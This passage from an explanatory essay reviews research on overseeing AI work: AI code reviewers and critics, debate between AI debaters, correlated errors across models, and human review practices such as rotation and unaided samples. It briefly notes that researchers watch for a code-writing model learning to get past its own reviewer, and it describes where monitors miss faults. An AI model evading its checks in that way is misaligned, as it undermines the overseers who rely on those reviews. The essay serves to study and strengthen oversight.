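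McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, second raters who read the criticism marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Second raters working without a critic did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have believed in a flaw that wasn't there.

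### What critics do in use

OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on every code change inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

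These figures show that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI deliberately accepted finding somewhat fewer bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. A review that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating one as a guarantee. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code. The researchers watch for signs that it is learning to get past its own checks. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on model-written and human-written code, though they have no direct way to measure this.

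Newer models still miss many faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a program for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. The models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. They rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

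Shen's company develops a tool that uses such reviewers, so Shen has no obvious reason to exaggerate their failures. A bigger problem is that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks. The reviewers judged the code against the request, so some of the faults they "missed" may have been disagreements about what the task was.

### Errors in the task itself

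A critic that judges an answer by the stated task can miss a fault in the task. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example in which a function used the wrong method to estimate interest-type rates between known values, and the reviewer had no specification saying which method to use. In all five attempts, an AI reviewer missed this, questioned whether the data were sorted, and declared the code correct. Across the functions tested, reviewers found between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the relevant convention was. They did well where a comment in the code stated the convention, since they could check the code against the comment.

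Models may need to be told to look beyond the task. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on questions with false or contradictory premises and found that most relied heavily on an explicit instruction to look for errors. Those models are now old, but the result still suggests the easy step of asking the critic what is wrong with the request before asking what is wrong with the code.

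More recent evidence comes from reviews of instruction files, which specify how coding agents should behave in a project. An error in such a file can affect everything the agent does there. One file specified a version of a programming language that did not yet exist. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 valid concerns about changes to these files and gave the changes to three AI review tools. The tools raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of those concerns. They almost never flagged instructions as possibly unnecessary or out of date.

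The test was strict because the tools could not search the web, which makes outdated facts hard to catch, and because a match required the same concern in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also did not measure how many of the concerns a second group of people would have raised. People disagree a lot about what to criticise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one human reviewer of a scientific paper made only about 26% of the criticisms that another had made. That is still far more than 4%, though reviewing a paper is a different task.

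Kim and colleagues also give the best evidence for AI critics. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, written either by AI or by the papers' original reviewers. They judged 60% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those by each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

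Yet three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of those criticisms addressed. An earlier comparison, *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found that eight older models concentrated on whether methods and experiments were sound. Experts also considered whether the problem was worth studying and whether the work was new. The models praised novelty but rarely criticised the lack of it.

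An AI critic is therefore useful alongside a human reviewer, especially when it can compare the answer with a complete source, but it is a poor replacement for someone who asks whether the task makes sense.

### How debate works

A critic can be wrong with nobody to contradict it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI argues back. A typical experiment goes like this:

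1. The researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to an AI debater.
2. The debaters write arguments, read each other's and reply, usually for a few rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

Debaters trained to win have a reason to expose each other's errors. Debate relies on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute.

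The first experiments on debate gave conflicting results, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

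When only the debaters have read a story, they know things the judge doesn't, and the story determines who is right. An overseer, by contrast, may have the same code as the agent but understand less of it. In two newer experiments, the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

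| Share of judges who were right | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the second experiment, the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate corrected some of them. The 16-point gain looks large partly because this group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The published percentages imply only about 90 judges, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

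Small groups did better. When people read a debate and voted without talking to one another, the group's answer was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. This is a reason for a company with several reviewers to collect their verdicts before they meet.

### The adviser who is wrong half the time

The single adviser in these experiments, a baseline called consultancy, is easier to beat than a real AI. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in half of the cases and tell it to be persuasive, so a judge who trusts it completely scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' experiment happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues report that judges become less accurate as the adviser gets stronger,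 because they agree with it more often.

The design usefully gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But it can't show which method is more accurate when the AI is usually right. The table below uses invented figures to show how the ranking can reverse. It assumes that judges of a debate don't know which answer the AI favours, and so do equally well whether that answer is right or wrong.

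| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right when the AI's own answer is right | 90% | 75% |
| Judge is right when the AI's own answer is wrong | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 85% | 75% |

Debate raises accuracy by ten percentage points in the experiment but lowers it by ten in practice. Judges still catch 75% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, so debate could be the better method of oversight even where it gives worse answers. However, they also reject 25% of the AI's correct answers, up from 10%.

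In a stronger baseline, the judge reads an argument for each answer, but neither side can reply. Recchia and colleagues mention earlier work in which this was the hardest baseline to beat. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from reading both sides, as it did for the people who reported illegal posts in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment.

Debate can raise an argument the overseer had not considered. A debater who has to argue that the new address feature is faulty has a strong reason to search the program for something like invoicing. But the researchers set the question and both answers in advance. If the question is whether customers can add and choose addresses, the duty to delete old ones is off topic. A broader question, such as whether the company should release the change, would let a debater raise that duty. The debater would also have to know about it, and in Carro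 and colleagues' experiment both debaters were copies of the same model.

### A second model often makes the same mistake

A model from another company may still share the first model's blind spots. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Other studies also find that models tend to fail together.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

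Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though this is weak evidence because the comparison covered only 46 science questions. Open-ended work shows a similar pattern. In a study by Kim and colleagues, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another about six times as much as human reviewers' criticisms did.

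A second opinion is less reassuring when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each judge whether code changes are faulty or sound, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of changes, and about 1.2% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.60, about 6.9% of those verdicts would be wrong. An engineer who hears that the second model agrees would then have reduced her risk of error by less than a third, though she may feel she has nearly eliminated it.

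A second model can still find more faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. Song worked alone and found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews, so these results need repeating.

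Song also tested whether a model reviews its work better in a new session, without access to the conversation that produced it. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in the new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A new session removes the conversation but not what the model learned in training, so it is a poor substitute for a fresh reviewer.

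People can also make models agree without realizing it. A paper from a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, describes how evaluators who steer several AI agents can produce agreement that looks independent. If the engineer asks three agents whether the checkout page is the riskiest part of the change, all three may say yes because of how she asked. One workshop paper is little evidence of how often this happens, but the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated the diagnoses that clinicians had given it. The engineer could ask each agent, in the same neutral words, what the change might break, and not mention her suspicion until all three have answered.

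### Someone who has just arrived

In 1984, the psychologist David Woods described how operators handled simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants. When a crew had misdiagnosed the problem, the correction tended to come from someone who had just arrived. De Keyser and Woods later studied what they called fixation errors, in which people fail to revise their view of a situation as evidence against it builds up.

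A newcomer has not yet explained any of that evidence away. The chess experiments also suggest that being fresh helps, since players who had just failed the first position took twice as long on the next one as players who came to it fresh. But a newcomer may also succeed partly because she is an extra person who knows something the others don't.

The second engineer can also lose her advantage quickly. Unlike a newcomer to a control room, who can read the instruments for herself, she will probably open the agent's summary first and start with the same list of parts as her colleague. To bring a fresh view, she should see the request and the code before the summary or her colleague's comments.

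A second reviewer also has to actually do the review. Yang and colleagues studied 2,870 changes to instruction files and found that more than 70% received no substantive review. A company that requires a second signature may get one without a substantive review behind it.

### Rotation and unaided samples

One way companies could build fresh views into their routine is to rotate reviewers, so that nobody checks the same agent or program for long. Rotation should reveal problems specific to one reviewer, such as a risk she dismissed months ago for a reason that no longer holds. If her successor finds many more faults of one kind, the first reviewer had probably stopped looking for them.

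Rotating reviewers does little about a framing that everyone shares. If all the engineers have spent a year reading lists from the same agent, and the agent never mentions invoicing, the next reviewer may overlook it too. Each change of reviewer also loses some knowledge of the project. Someone who has just joined may not know that an invoicing program exists.

The other way is to have people review a random sample of changes without any AI output. Different reviewers assess the same changes through the normal process, which the company also uses for the rest. If the unaided reviewers keep raising invoicing and the aided ones never do, the company has found a gap in the agent's framing. Choosing at random matters because unaided reviewers who get only the cases the agent is unsure about will never see the ones where it is confidently wrong.

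Samples are much less informative about rare faults. They can catch an omission that happens every week, but they can't rule out a rare, disastrous one. Suppose unaided reviewers find 40% of the faults in the changes they read, and they find none in a sample of 100 changes. The true share of faulty changes could still be as high as about 7%.

Researchers have hardly tested either measure in AI oversight. Experiments such as Shi and colleagues' show that unaided people can catch errors that assisted people miss, but the unaided groups had not spent months working with the AI beforehand. An engineer who reviews work unaided but uses the agent for the rest of the week may not be independent of it. The Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI once they were using it for other patients. A company could check for this by giving part of each sample to people from a team that doesn't use the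 agent.
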